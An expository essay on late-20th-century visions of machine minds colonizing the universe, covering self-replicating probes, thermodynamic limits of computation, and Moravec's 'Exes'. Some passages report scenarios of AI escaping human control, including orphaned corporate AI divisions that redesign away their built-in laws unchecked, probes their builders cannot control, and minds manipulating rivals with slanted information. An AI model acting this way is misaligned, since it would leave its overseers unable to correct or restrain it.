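# Cosmological visions of machine intelligence spreading through the universe

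## Who imagined machine minds filling the universe, and the physics they used

Between the late 1970s and the early 2000s, a small number of physicists, roboticists and futurists argued that intelligence will leave Earth as machinery, multiply among the stars, and turn the lifeless matter there into matter that thinks. Their proposals differ, even in the kind of universe they assume, but most describe the same steps. Machines become as capable as people. They move into space, where they don't need the elaborate life support that people do, and make more of themselves from local material. Eventually most of the matter within reach is used for computation. Humans may take part by uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer. Otherwise, the usual outcome is succession, in which machine minds replace humans as the leading form of intelligence.

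Moravec (1992) set out nearly all of this vision in the opening paragraph of *Pigs in Cyberspace*. He wrote that "Earth-adapted biological humans" are poorly equipped to colonize the universe, and that organizations of ever more intelligent robots will do it instead. As the robots spread, less unclaimed territory remains, so success comes to depend on getting more use out of the matter they already hold. He compared this to the miniaturization that had made computers a trillion times more powerful than mechanical calculators. Carried far enough, this process turns the inhabited part of the universe into what he called a cyberspace, where all matter has been rebuilt to compute or store data.

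### The people and their texts

Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, came to the subject through cosmology. In *Time Without End*, Dyson (1979) asked whether life could continue forever in a universe that never stops expanding. The paper grew out of four lectures he gave at New York University in autumn 1978 and was published in *Reviews of Modern Physics*. He complained that earlier authors on the end of the universe wrote as if they were "begging us not to take them seriously". The life he imagined did not have to be mechanical, but he counted sentient computers among its possible forms.

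Frank Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University, assumed the opposite kind of universe, one that collapses. In 1986 he published "Cosmological limits on computation" in the *International Journal of Theoretical Physics* and, with the astrophysicist John Barrow, the book *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. He wrote a popular version, *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), in which he argued that computers near the end of time will bring back everyone who has ever lived. The astronomer Ćirković calls that book the most controversial item in *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, his annotated bibliography of scientific work on the far future. But in *Entropy and Eschatology*, he ranks Tipler's 1986 paper with Dyson's as a landmark of the field.

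Hans Moravec was the roboticist of the group. According to Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, Moravec helped design planetary rovers for NASA while working on his doctorate at Stanford. He later joined the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) pointed out that small probes already crossed the solar system unharmed by vacuum, radiation and extremes of temperature, while people had to bring a piece of Earth with them. He argued that once such machines matched human intelligence, they would have an overwhelming advantage in space industry. "We may be able to keep up", he added, "but only by profoundly changing ourselves." Harvard University Press published his book *Mind Children* in 1988, and his essay *The Age of Robots* is dated June 1993.

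*Pigs in Cyberspace* began as a talk at a 1992 conference on library technology in Chicago, according to a record at Elon University. In March 1993 Moravec published it in *Extropy*, the magazine of the Extropians, a circle of transhumanists (people who want to use technology to go beyond human biological limits). Max More founded and edited the magazine, and Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy* lists seventeen issues between 1988 and 1996. The other contents of the issue give some idea of the essay's first readers. In the table of contents that Neural's *Extropy n.2* reproduces, the essay comes directly between More's editorial and an article by Hal Finney on electronic cash, and some of the later pages cover molecular computers and Ayn Rand.

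Two more writers brought the idea to larger audiences. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that intelligence would eventually saturate the matter and energy of the universe. Hugo de Garis, who worked on hardware for artificial brains, wrote in *The Artilect War* (2005) that he expected godlike machines and a war among humans over whether to build them.

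They all built on earlier ideas. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer Bernal had already imagined mechanized beings free of organic matter and spread over immense stretches of space and time. Tipler said Bernal's ideas, which reached him through Dyson, were the "ultimate source" of his own theory. He said he had taken only the term "Omega Point" from the other predecessor, the Jesuit paleontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin.

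### Universes that end and universes that do not

Whether thought can go on forever depends first on how long the universe lasts. Cosmologists of the 1970s worked with two simple cases: an open universe, which expands forever, and a closed universe, which is dense enough for gravity to stop the expansion and pull everything back together in a final collapse.

Dyson wrote the closed case as a pair of equations for the radius R of the universe and the time t:

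R = cT₀(1 − cos ψ), t = T₀(ψ − sin ψ)

Here c is the speed of light, T₀ is a constant that astronomers could in principle measure, and ψ is a clock variable. In a closed universe, the radius is zero at ψ = 0, grows to a maximum of 2cT₀ at ψ = π, and shrinks back to zero at ψ = 2π, when a total time of 2πT₀ has passed. Dyson put T₀ at no less than ten billion years, so a closed universe would last at least sixty billion years. In the open case, hyperbolic functions replace the sine and cosine, and both radius and time grow without limit.

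In these models, density alone determined both the universe's geometry and whether it would expand forever or collapse. Ćirković explains that with dark energy, for which observers found strong evidence in 1998, even a universe with closed geometry can expand forever.

Dyson summarized the common view as a choice between "being fried in a closed universe or frozen in an open one." A closed universe eventually collapses, and the radiation that fills space grows hotter as space shrinks. An open universe expands forever, and the danger there is heat death, an idea that Ćirković traces to Hermann Helmholtz in 1854. Anything that does work, including a living cell or a computer, relies on energy flowing from something hotter to something colder. Each such flow raises entropy, a measure of disorder, and reduces the temperature difference that drives it. Once entropy reaches its maximum, no differences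 remain and no more work can be done.

Physicists had begun to doubt that the universe would ever reach maximum entropy. Steven Frautschi argued in 1982 that entropy in an expanding universe approaches its maximum without reaching it, so processes continue indefinitely, though they become ever fewer and weaker. Ćirković, who lists Frautschi's paper, adds that this conclusion fails in universes with event horizons.

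An event horizon is a boundary from beyond which no signal can ever reach a given observer, however long the observer waits. It differs from the ordinary limit of what telescopes can see, which moves outward as light from farther away has time to arrive. In Dyson's open universe, the number of visible galaxies grows as the square of time, so anyone who waits long enough can see any galaxy. Black holes have event horizons. A whole universe can have them too, if space between two places stretches so fast that light never closes the gap, or if the universe collapses before light has time to cross. Event horizons matter a great deal for plans to spread a single mind or civilization across space, because parts that can never again exchange signals have become separate minds.

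### Bits, heat and storage

To apply physics to thought, these authors measured both brains and machines in bits. If a system can pass to any one of N equally likely next states, the change carries log₂ N bits, so a coin toss carries one bit and a choice among thirty-two options carries five. A rock scores zero because its next state is entirely predictable. Moravec worked an example with the PDP-10, a standard research computer of the 1970s. Each of its instructions combined one of 2⁵ commands with one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which makes 5 + 4 + 18 = 27 bits, and the machine carried out a million instructions a second. For the brain, he counted forty billion neurons, each able to switch a thousand times a second, which gave 40 trillion bits a second. After correcting for instruction sequences that lead to the same result, he concluded that a brain was equivalent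 to about a million PDP-10s.

Handling bits has a minimum price in energy, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit releases heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

where T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The reasoning is short. A memory cell that may hold 0 or 1 has two possible physical states, and after someone resets it to 0, whatever it held before, it has one. Entropy in the cell has gone down, so entropy somewhere else has to go up by at least as much, and it does so as heat. The ln 2 is simply the logarithm of that reduction from two states to one.

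Landauer's limit is 2.8 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 K, about room temperature. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) gives this figure and reports an experiment that erased bits in tiny magnets and measured heat within two standard deviations of the limit. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) describes the first laboratory test, which used a single microscopic particle in a trap with two wells, one for 0 and one for 1. When the experimenters pushed the particle into the chosen well slowly enough, the average heat came down to the limit.

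Two features of the limit matter for the far future. First, it is proportional to temperature, so at 2.7 K, the present temperature of empty space, a joule is enough to erase about a hundred times as many bits as in a warm room. Second, it applies only to erasure. It sets no minimum energy for keeping a bit in memory, a point that *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) stresses, or for a reversible operation, one whose input can be worked out from its output. *Approaching Landauer's Bound In A Spin-Encoded Quantum Computer* (2023) cites an experiment in which reversible operations gave off much less heat than kT ln 2.

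Storage has a ceiling of its own. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published a limit on the entropy S, and therefore on the information, that a region can hold:

S ≤ 2πkRE/ħc

R is the radius of a sphere around the region, E is all the energy inside it, including the energy equivalent of its mass, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The most information an object can store is proportional to its energy times its size. The idea came from thought experiments with black holes. Bekenstein (2005), in *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, recalls imagining an object lowered gently to the edge of a black hole, so that it adds as little energy as possible when it falls in. The object's entropy disappears from the outside world, while the black hole, which has its own entropy, grows only slightly. If a small, light object could hold unlimited entropy, total entropy would decrease,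 violating the second law of thermodynamics. The bound prevents this. Bekenstein restricted it to isolated systems whose own gravity is weak, and physicists have proposed counterexamples to it for decades.

Dividing the Bekenstein bound on entropy by k ln 2 gives the limit in bits. A kilogram of matter in a sphere ten centimetres in radius could hold up to 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. For comparison, Tipler took 10¹⁵ bits as the best estimate for a human brain. For a single hydrogen atom, with a radius of a ten-billionth of a metre, the formula gives about four million bits, or half a megabyte, close to the "about a megabyte" that Moravec quoted. The bound is only a maximum, and it doesn't show how to build a memory that comes anywhere near it.

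### Matter or structure

All of this physics concerns information, so it applies to minds only if information can capture a mind. Dyson asked, "Is the basis of consciousness matter or structure?" That is, would a copy of his brain with the same structure but made of different materials think it was him?

Dyson asked whether consciousness depends on matter or on structure. If it depends on matter, he reasoned, it can never leave flesh and blood. It will always need liquid water, warmth and a steady supply of energy, and since a galaxy has only a finite supply, it will not last forever. If it depends on structure, life can move into whatever material suits the conditions, even a cloud of charged dust grains. Dyson adopted structure as a working hypothesis because, he said, he was a philosophical optimist.

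Every other scheme also assumes that a mind is a pattern or program that can run on different hardware. Moravec described an uploaded personality as "a pattern impressed on electronic hardware", which could move between machines as a program does. Tipler went further and defined the soul as a program that runs on a computer called the brain. (Both men called uploading "downloading".) Without this assumption, probes could still copy themselves, and robots could still take planets apart to build computers. But no one inside those machines would think or feel anything, so there would be no one to live endlessly, be restored from the dead or make up the vast future populations.

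The assumption combines a weaker claim, that materials other than living tissue can carry a mind, with a stronger one, that a copy of a particular person's pattern is that person. The weaker claim could be true without the stronger, since a copy might sincerely think it was Dyson, as in his question, and still be somebody else. Dyson's plan for survival needs only the weaker claim, but uploading as a way to escape death needs both.

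Moravec supported the stronger claim with a story of gradual replacement. As an ageing brain fails, surgeons replace it bit by bit with electronic parts that work at least as well, until nothing of the original remains, "but our thoughts and awareness continue." The story is persuasive because no single step looks like a death. But Moravec assumes that awareness survives each substitution, which is the point in dispute.

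Tipler defended the weaker claim with Alan Turing's test. He argued that a machine that can converse for years exactly as a person does is a person, because behaviour is also the only evidence anyone has about other people. He disputed the mathematician Roger Penrose's argument that human beings cannot be machines because they can see the truth of certain mathematical statements that a given machine can never prove. Tipler drew on an old reply to the philosopher John Lucas, who had made the same argument before Penrose. Everyone except Lucas can affirm the sentence "John Lucas cannot consistently make this judgment" without contradiction, yet nobody concludes that Lucas has a lesser kind of mind.

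The reply weakens Penrose's argument, but that argument is about what machines can do, whereas Dyson was asking about experience. A machine that passed every test of conversation would answer his question only for people who already accept behaviour as the standard. He thought an answer might instead come "fairly soon" from progress in experimental biology.

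## How self-copying probes would spread from star to star

If a mind can run on any hardware, it can travel in a small machine. But *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) puts the number of stars in the Milky Way at about 250 billion, and no civilization would want to build a spacecraft for each one. A von Neumann probe makes that unnecessary by building copies of itself from the material it finds at its destination. The copies then fly on to other stars.

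The name "von Neumann probe" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who worked out in theory how a machine could reproduce. Such a machine seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. *A Self-Reproducing Interstellar Probe* (Freitas, 1980) outlines von Neumann's solution, a box with a long tail of coded instructions that describe only the box. The box follows the instructions to build a second box, then copies the tail and attaches the copy. Living cells also use their DNA both as instructions to follow and as text to copy.

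Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, credit Michael Arbib with the first suggestion in the scientific literature, in 1974, that self-copying probes could explore the stars. Tipler took up the idea in a 1980 paper titled "Extraterrestrial Intelligent Beings Do Not Exist," according to Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026). He inferred from the absence of alien probes that there are no aliens. His case for the probe design rests on cost. In a passage that Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar Probes Moving Beyond Bracewell* (2026) quotes, he wrote that a civilization need only build enough probes to make sure that one copies itself in another solar system. Probes would then spread through the rest of the galaxy "with no further expense to the original species." He also thought probes would make better messengers than radio because they could send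 a message without anyone having to guess the right frequency, for example by building a Coca-Cola sign a thousand miles across and putting it in orbit.

### One cycle, from launch to relaunch

Freitas published a detailed design the same year. He started from Daedalus, a British Interplanetary Society study of an uncrewed fusion craft that would fly past Barnard's star, about six light years away. His own probe, REPRO, had to stop there, which made it enormous. Each change of speed multiplies the mass of the craft about a hundredfold, because nearly all of it is fuel. Slowing a 1,000-tonne payload takes a 107,000-tonne vehicle, and accelerating that vehicle takes one of 10.7 million tonnes.

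REPRO sets out from orbit around Jupiter, fires its engines for four years and reaches 12% of the speed of light. It coasts for 43 years while a few robots maintain it. Then it drops its empty first stage, turns around and brakes for another four years. It enters orbit around a small moon of a giant planet and lands a 443-tonne package that Freitas called SEED.

SEED holds nine kinds of robot, among them miners, refiners, fabricators and assemblers. Balloon factories float in the giant planet's atmosphere and extract fuel for the next flight. For the first 500 years the robots mostly make more robots, so their total mass M grows exponentially from its starting value M₀:

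M(t) = M₀ e^(6.66 t/500)

Here t is the time in years. After 500 years the mass has grown about 780-fold, to a factory of 346,000 tonnes. The factory then needs another 500 years to build and fuel one new REPRO. If the original 443 tonnes of robots built the ship directly, they would need 390,000 years. If the robots instead kept multiplying for a second 500 years before starting on ships, the resulting factory could launch three REPROs every two years.

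A copying error in the instructions would pass to every descendant, so Freitas gave SEED six identical memories. Three stay near the factory, and robots bury the other three on the far side of the moon. When the factory needs data, it compares two memories and uses a third to settle any disagreement. Before each launch, the new ship receives data checked against at least three of the originals. Freitas still expected some errors to get through, and asked whether probes would evolve. Assuming a mutation rate typical of living things, he estimated that significant evolution would take about a million generations, or a billion years at a thousand years per generation, while the probes would explore the whole galaxy in about ten million years. But if probes met and exchanged instructions, in a kind of sexual reproduction, he thought evolution could take as little as one to ten million years,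 and that predators and prey could appear among them in that time.

Self-copying probes are worthwhile only for large projects. Freitas estimated that REPRO, his self-copying probe, would cost a hundred times as much as Daedalus. In *Comparison of reproducing and nonreproducing starprobe strategies for galactic exploration*, Valdes and Freitas (1980) found that self-copying probes do better than single-use ones when a search covers more than a thousand stars and extends beyond a hundred light years.

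### Why the travellers would be machines

The definition of a von Neumann probe allows for a human crew. Armstrong and Sandberg, who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, point out that a ship carrying several couples, life support and a factory would qualify, since the factory could build more ships and the couples could have children to crew them. But the ship would weigh thousands of tonnes, could accelerate only gently, and would have to keep a small society functioning for the whole voyage. The biologist Leonard Ornstein wrote in *Extraterrestrial intelligence* (1982) that Tipler had replaced the human-like colonists of earlier authors with machines because such colonists were fragile and expensive to support. Moravec had already made much the same case for machines within the solar system.

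Tipler took this reasoning much further than Freitas did. His *From 2100 to the End of Time* describes a craft with a mass of no more than a kilogram, a few grams of which hold a simulated city of thousands of uploaded humans and artificial minds. Humans can tolerate acceleration of only a few times Earth's gravity, and only briefly. A computer can tolerate far more, and its simulated passengers would feel ordinary gravity throughout. They could also slow the computer's clock until a voyage of years seemed shorter than a blink. Tipler therefore thought it very unlikely that anyone with a biological body would ever travel between the stars. But a probe could build a base on arrival and assemble biological humans from stored records, according to Sandberg's *The Tiplerian Scenario*, a summary of Tipler's books.

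Tipler's craft annihilates matter with antimatter and reaches 90% of light speed on "a few kilograms of fuel". The relativistic rocket equation supports him, up to a point. It gives the change in speed Δv as

Δv = c tanh[(u/c) ln(m₀/m₁)]

where c is the speed of light, u is the effective speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the mass before the burn and m₁ the mass after it. If all the exhaust leaves at light speed, a one-kilogram craft needs about 3.4 kilograms of fuel to reach 90%. But Tipler leaves out braking. Stopping again with the same engine multiplies the starting mass by the same factor a second time, which brings the fuel to 18 kilograms. With the exhaust speed that Armstrong and Sandberg consider achievable, 58% of light speed, it comes to about 160 kilograms. That is still tiny beside REPRO, so small payloads keep most of their advantage.

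### What sets the pace

Tipler's craft travels at 90% of light speed and reaches the nearest star in five years. Its passengers mine asteroids, build new computers and ships, and send the ships onward. In his account, they settle the Milky Way in under a million years, the Local Group (the small cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way) in another ten million, and the much larger Virgo Cluster in another hundred million.

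Making enough probes takes only a small part of that time. If every probe makes two copies, 38 rounds of copying produce more probes than the Milky Way has stars. Even at Freitas's thousand years a round, that takes 38,000 years. The galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light years across, so a straight flight across it at Tipler's speed takes longer, 111,000 years.

But a probe that stops at every star on its way has to copy itself far more often. Suppose that each hop covers d light years at a fraction v of light speed, and that each stop lasts s years. The frontier then advances at a speed, in light years per year, of

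w = d / (d/v + s)

Crossing the disc takes 10,000 hops of ten light years each. At 90% of light speed and with one-year stops, the crossing takes 121,000 years. With Freitas's thousand-year stops, it takes about ten million years, almost all of it spent copying. Hops of a thousand light years cut the crossing to 211,000 years, even with thousand-year stops. The probes can therefore meet Tipler's limit of a million years only if they make short hops with stops of less than about ninety years, or if they skip most of the stars they pass.

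Slow rockets make copying time unimportant again, though Tipler overestimated how quickly they could spread. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, claims that probes with present-day rockets could cover the galaxy within 100 million years, even though they would need 40,000 years to reach the nearest star. At that speed, crossing the disc alone would take about 900 million years. Centauri Dreams reports a more realistic estimate by the astronomer Jason Wright of two billion years for probes as fast as the Voyager spacecraft. Even two billion years is much shorter than the age of the galaxy.

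### Selection at the frontier

Tipler knew that the builders might lose control of their probes, but he argued that nobody controls their biological descendants in the far future either. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, asked what those descendants would be like if many independent colonies competed for new territory. He announced his paper on the question on the Extropians' mailing list in March 1998, and in the July version he thanks Tipler, Sandberg and Hal Finney for comments.

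In the model that Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, sets out, "seeds" land at "oases" such as stars, grow into colonies and launch more seeds. Whoever arrives first owns the oasis, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty one ahead of ships that travel at a large fraction of light speed. Colonies differ in what they want and act on their own. For each successful landing, the number of successful landings in the next generation at the frontier is

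G = R / (C × A)

where R is the resources a colony has available for seeds when it launches them, C is the cost of one seed, and A is the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the trip.

Suppose a colony can launch a thousand seeds and one in ten survives, so G is 100. A rival colony could launch earlier, or put more resources into each seed to make it faster, and still have two successors. Its descendants move ahead of the others and take the next oases. Some then give up more of their surplus for speed, and this continues until no surplus is left. At a stable frontier G equals one, so on average only one seed from each oasis survives to found a new colony, however many the colony launches. The colonists at the front are those who have found the fastest average speed they can sustain.

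Tough seeds are extremely valuable in such a race. If a seed faces a constant danger per light year and has a one-in-a-trillion chance of arriving, halving the danger raises that chance to one in a million.

This selection works against colonies that spend resources on art, safety or the happiness of their members, because they have less left for seeds and faster colonies overtake them. Even if the first colonists valued such things highly, the ones at the frontier many generations later might not. In Hanson's model, though, colonists who fall behind leave large amounts of resources untouched because they are in a hurry to catch up.

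The outcome depends on Hanson's assumption that no one coordinates the race. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) says that what our descendants will be like depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. Tipler thought they couldn't coordinate. He argued that no government could control a galaxy because no message travels faster than light, and that intelligent life would eventually look like "a horde of locusts". Unlike Hanson, he thought this expansion was necessary, because life would eventually die out if the matter it may use were limited.

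The amount of resources needed for the extra speed also matters. Reflective Disequilibrium (2012) imagines two neighbouring civilizations that begin expanding at about the same time. The "Eudaimonians" fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the "Locusts" care only about expanding as fast as possible. If reaching near-maximum speed takes almost everything a star system can supply, the Locusts take most of the universe, but if it takes very little, the Eudaimonians can match them and still have nearly all their resources left.

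### A launch to every galaxy within reach

Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations suggest that spreading quickly would take few resources. They assumed that people will eventually be able to reproduce any natural process under their own control and automate any task. Their plan begins with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. The panels power machines that mine the planet and launch the material into orbit around the Sun, where other machines turn it into mirrors and collectors. These send energy back to Mercury, which speeds up the mining. They allowed five years to process each batch of material and assumed that only a tenth of the energy goes into lifting it. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material is removed in the last four.

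The collectors then power electromagnetic guns that fire probes directly at other galaxies. Because the probes coast between galaxies, a longer trip takes more time but hardly any more energy, so there is little reason to stop on the way. Each probe carries a 30-gram replicator (the part that does the copying) and a rocket to slow it down. For each of three speeds, the table lists the launch mass, the number of galaxies within reach given the expansion of the universe, and how long the collectors would have to run to power the launches.

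| Launch speed | Braking rocket | Mass of probe | Galaxies within reach | Collecting time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% of light speed | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 5 kilograms | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

These times allow for spare probes, two per galaxy at the lower speeds and forty at the highest. On arrival, each replicator would build its own collectors and send probes to the stars of its new galaxy. Replicators would then reach nearly every accessible star within two or three generations. Armstrong and Sandberg use this to argue against Hanson, whose selection effect needs many generations. With so few, colonies would have little opportunity to drift from their founders' values.

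Their reply is strong against gradual drift but less so against competition at the start, because they expect rival groups to rush to claim the universe first. *Space races* acknowledges that the plan is "not optimized for speed", so internal competition might lead to different strategies.

The small numbers also depend heavily on the 30-gram replicator. Armstrong and Sandberg justify its mass by noting that a one-gram acorn grows into an oak. But an acorn has soil, air and water, while their replicator has to start on a bare asteroid. If the replicator weighs 500 tonnes, the upper limit they take from Freitas's work, the six hours become 11,400 years.

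They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of the design, because small changes in either have huge effects. At 99% of light speed, a speck of about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade, which is the most they assume a probe can survive. The number of probes needed for one to arrive is

R = e^(dAρ)

where d is the distance, A the probe's cross-section and ρ the number of dangerous specks per unit of volume. For the farthest galaxies this gives about 31, which they rounded up to 40. With ten times as much dust, it would be more than 500 trillion. Rockets are just as sensitive. If the fission rocket's exhaust were half as fast, the 35-tonne probe would have to weigh about 30 million tonnes.

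Better brakes would help, such as a magnetic sail, which could slow a probe by pushing against the magnetic field of the galaxy ahead. *Eternity in six hours* leaves such devices out to keep its estimates conservative. *Self replicating probes in SETI* (2022) lists magnetic sails, lightsails and beamed power among its propulsion options.

### What no one has built

No spacecraft has reached even a thousandth of the speed of light, and none has stopped at another star. No one has made antimatter by the kilogram or built a mine on another planet. Nor has anyone built the machine central to all these plans, one that can dig up raw rock and turn it into a complete copy of itself. Freitas could cite simple mechanical devices from the 1950s that reproduced, but only in specially prepared surroundings.

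Electronics may be the hardest part to copy. Freitas calculated that the robots needed to make the factory's computers would alone weigh more than one and a half times as much as the whole of SEED. He solved this by having some of them spend 267 years making more robots before they started on computers. A simpler probe could bring its microchips from home and make only its cruder parts on site, but the supply of chips would limit how many descendants it could have.

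## Moravec's Exes and the conversion of matter into mind

Self-copying machines would let a civilization reach new matter. Moravec thought that once such machines had neighbours on every side and no empty space left to claim, they would turn their own bodies into computers. He expected this change to spread eventually to everything within reach, including Earth.

Moravec developed the scenario over seven years. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes the finished state, a universe of computing matter. *The Age of Robots* (1993), which he contributed to the first Extropy Institute conference the following spring, explains how the first free machines get into space and coins the word "Ex" for them. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* (1995) describes how that beginning leads to the finished state. *The Senses Have no Future* (1997) keeps most of that text but replaces "Exes" with "robots". His book *Robot: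 Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (1999) retells the whole sequence.

### Two ways off Earth

Moravec's account starts with robots taking over all human work. He expected four generations of general-purpose robots, each lasting about a decade, with the abilities of a reptile in the 2000s, a mammal in the 2010s, a primate in the 2020s and a human in the 2030s. As of late 2026, AI systems are ahead of his schedule in reasoning and can prove famous mathematical conjectures. Robot bodies are behind schedule, and the general-purpose robot he expected by 2010 is still not common in homes.

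In this account, by about 2050 people live on pensions funded by taxes on fully automated companies. Voters set the taxes and control the companies' goals. Each company's software contains an enlarged version of corporate law, so a properly built company has no desire to cheat. "Police" clauses oblige law-abiding companies to act together against a rogue one, and antitrust clauses force companies that grow too large to split up.

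The companies' research is then pushed into space because Earth's taxes on large, dangerous facilities are high, while customers keep demanding new products that only huge experiments can produce. A small "seed" colony on an asteroid could use local material and sunlight to grow to almost any size, and send its designs back to Earth by radio.

The trouble begins when a parent company fails and its research division keeps running, with no owner, taxes or customers. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 interview with Moravec for *Wired*, quotes him calling the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife." The division still has its built-in laws, but it rarely meets the situations they cover. It also keeps redesigning itself, and no voter checks whether the laws survive each revision.

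People can leave Earth too. Moravec would let everyone on Earth improve their health, strength, intelligence and lifespan, but only within broadly human limits. A person who became an expandable robot could wreck the planet, by accident or on purpose, and corporate law would not restrain them. So anyone who wants more has to give up legal standing as a human being. They lose police protection, their income, the vote and the right to live on Earth. In return they receive a payment large enough to set up a homestead in space, and nobody interferes with them again. Moravec thought voters might let people leave behind, as a hedge, a copy of themselves altered to prefer staying.

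Moravec used the name Exes for both the former humans and the orphaned company divisions. In *We, robots?*, a review of *Robot*, Dewdney (1999) read all of the book's regulations as ways to move superintelligences off the planet. The regulations protect Earth for a while, but they also create a population nearby that nobody controls.

### Trade, mergers and predators

Exes swap design ideas, so it eventually matters little which of them used to be human. As they specialize, some defend territory near the Sun or among the comets, and others leave for the stars. They trade inventions, skills and whole personalities, and they merge, divide and found colonies. Parasites evolve, many of them from parts of larger beings. Moravec compared the scene to pond water under a microscope, though its creatures range up to the size of planets.

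Moravec expected little open war. "Fighting wastes energy," he told Platt, "and a third entity can eat the pieces." But he thought an Ex that fell behind its neighbours would probably lose everything to one of them, which would reuse its space, matter, energy and useful ideas. He said this might routinely happen to people who stay on Earth too long before leaving.

Readers disagreed about how dangerous a place Moravec was describing. In a mailing-list discussion, Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, quoted the relevant passages from *Robot*. In them, some ex-humans spend their payment on fast starships and flee in an unexpected direction, "morsels too tiny to be worth pursuit." Others arrange in advance the terms on which an established Ex will absorb them. Atkins (2001), replying under the same subject line, objected that none of the passages shows Exes waiting in orbit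 to destroy new arrivals. That is correct, but newcomers are still in danger because they arrive among larger and faster competitors. Easton (1999), in *The Reference Library*, took the book to mean that natural selection guarantees there will be predators able to absorb any Ex that cannot resist or escape.

Exes mostly rebuild themselves instead of having offspring, which allows much larger changes than biological evolution does. An animal species cannot replace its neurons with silicon in one step, but Exes, like engineers, can keep a good design and change the material, as bridge builders kept the arch when they went from stone to iron. Selection still operates, because no mind can fully predict how something more complex than itself will behave. Exes that make one huge mistake, or too many small ones, die out.

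Since foresight is unreliable, Moravec expected Exes to rely on what had worked before. He suggested that each would divide its mental makeup into a detailed design that changes often and a "constitution" of general principles, which the Ex would deliberately not question and hardly ever change. He called these constitutions "both the DNA and the moral code of the postbiological world." An Ex would occasionally amend its constitution slightly or copy part of another's. Exes with effective constitutions would become more common and those with poor ones would disappear, so the constitutions would evolve over long periods.

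### Why a settler becomes a computer

An Ex can grow by taking over raw matter only at the edge of the settled region, because further in, its neighbours already hold everything around it. Blair recorded that Moravec compared the machines at the edge to frontiersmen and those in the interior to white-collar workers, who compete by thinking.

Interior Exes still want more territory, and they compete for it by outwitting one another. One that understands matter better than its neighbour can take space by force or by a convincing offer to merge. One that understands minds better can send gifts of useful information, slanted to gradually turn the recipient to the sender's purposes. Moravec judged that the more powerful mind would almost always win. Intelligence is therefore the best weapon and defence, and an Ex with a fixed supply of matter can become more intelligent only by using that matter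 better. To keep up with its neighbours and hold its territory, each Ex has to convert inert lumps, then limbs and sense organs, into computing parts, and make those parts smaller so that more of them fit.

Ordinary matter leaves plenty of room for such improvement. According to *Progress in Robotics* (Case, 2000), Moravec's *Robot* describes the best chips of the 1990s as having features 100 atoms wide and switching 100 billion times a second. The limits are features one atom wide and 100 trillion switches a second, because faster switching would break chemical bonds. To exceed these limits, Moravec turned to speculative materials such as "Higgsinium", which would be a trillion times as dense as normal matter and switch a million times as fast. Its atoms would contain particles called Higgsinos, which no experiment has found.

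Once a region has become cyberspace, physical bodies no longer matter. Minds become software that moves among linked machines, and an Ex defends a share of the computing power instead of a piece of space.

The faster a mind thinks, the longer signals seem to take to reach it. Moravec imagined a mind that lives a year of subjective time in one second. Light crosses the Earth's diameter in 0.04 seconds, which such a mind would experience as about two weeks. A message from the Sun, which takes eight minutes to arrive, would seem to take about 500 years. The parts of a mind spread over a large region would almost never hear from one another. Moravec expected distance to help keep minds separate, so competition and selection would continue inside cyberspace.

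Moravec pictured the settlement of space as two waves. In the first, machines spread outward and turn raw matter into more machines. In the second, which starts later in the interior of the settled region, those machines turn into cyberspace. The second wave is faster, so it eventually catches the first and becomes "a bubble of Mind expanding at near lightspeed."

How soon it does so depends on the two speeds. If the first wave moves at speed v₁ and has a head start of T years, and the second moves at speed v₂, they meet at a distance of

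D = v₁v₂T / (v₂ − v₁)

D is in light years when speeds are given as fractions of light speed. Suppose the first wave has a head start of a thousand years and the second wave moves at 99% of light speed. The second wave catches a first wave moving at 50% of light speed after about 1,000 light years, and one moving at 90% after about 9,900. If the first settlers also travel at 99%, as in Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest design, the second wave never catches them. Moravec's picture therefore requires the first settlers to be fairly slow.

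Software can travel at light speed, but only to a machine that can receive it. Such machines exist only behind the frontier, so hardware has to arrive before software can spread any further. To overtake the first wave, the second would need better probes as well as better minds, and Moravec gave no design for such a probe.

### Counting the cities

Moravec estimated how many people such a cyberspace could hold, starting from 10¹⁵ bits for a human mind. *Robot* arrives at almost the same number from the brain's 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons, which store 8 × 10¹⁴ bits at about one byte each.

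A body and its immediate surroundings take a thousand times more, which brings one person to 10¹⁸ bits and a city of a million to 10²⁴. Moravec put the number of atoms in the solar system at 10⁵⁶ and assumed that a hundred atoms could store a bit. The solar system could then store 10⁵⁴ bits, which is enough for

10⁵⁴ / 10²⁴ = 10³⁰ cities

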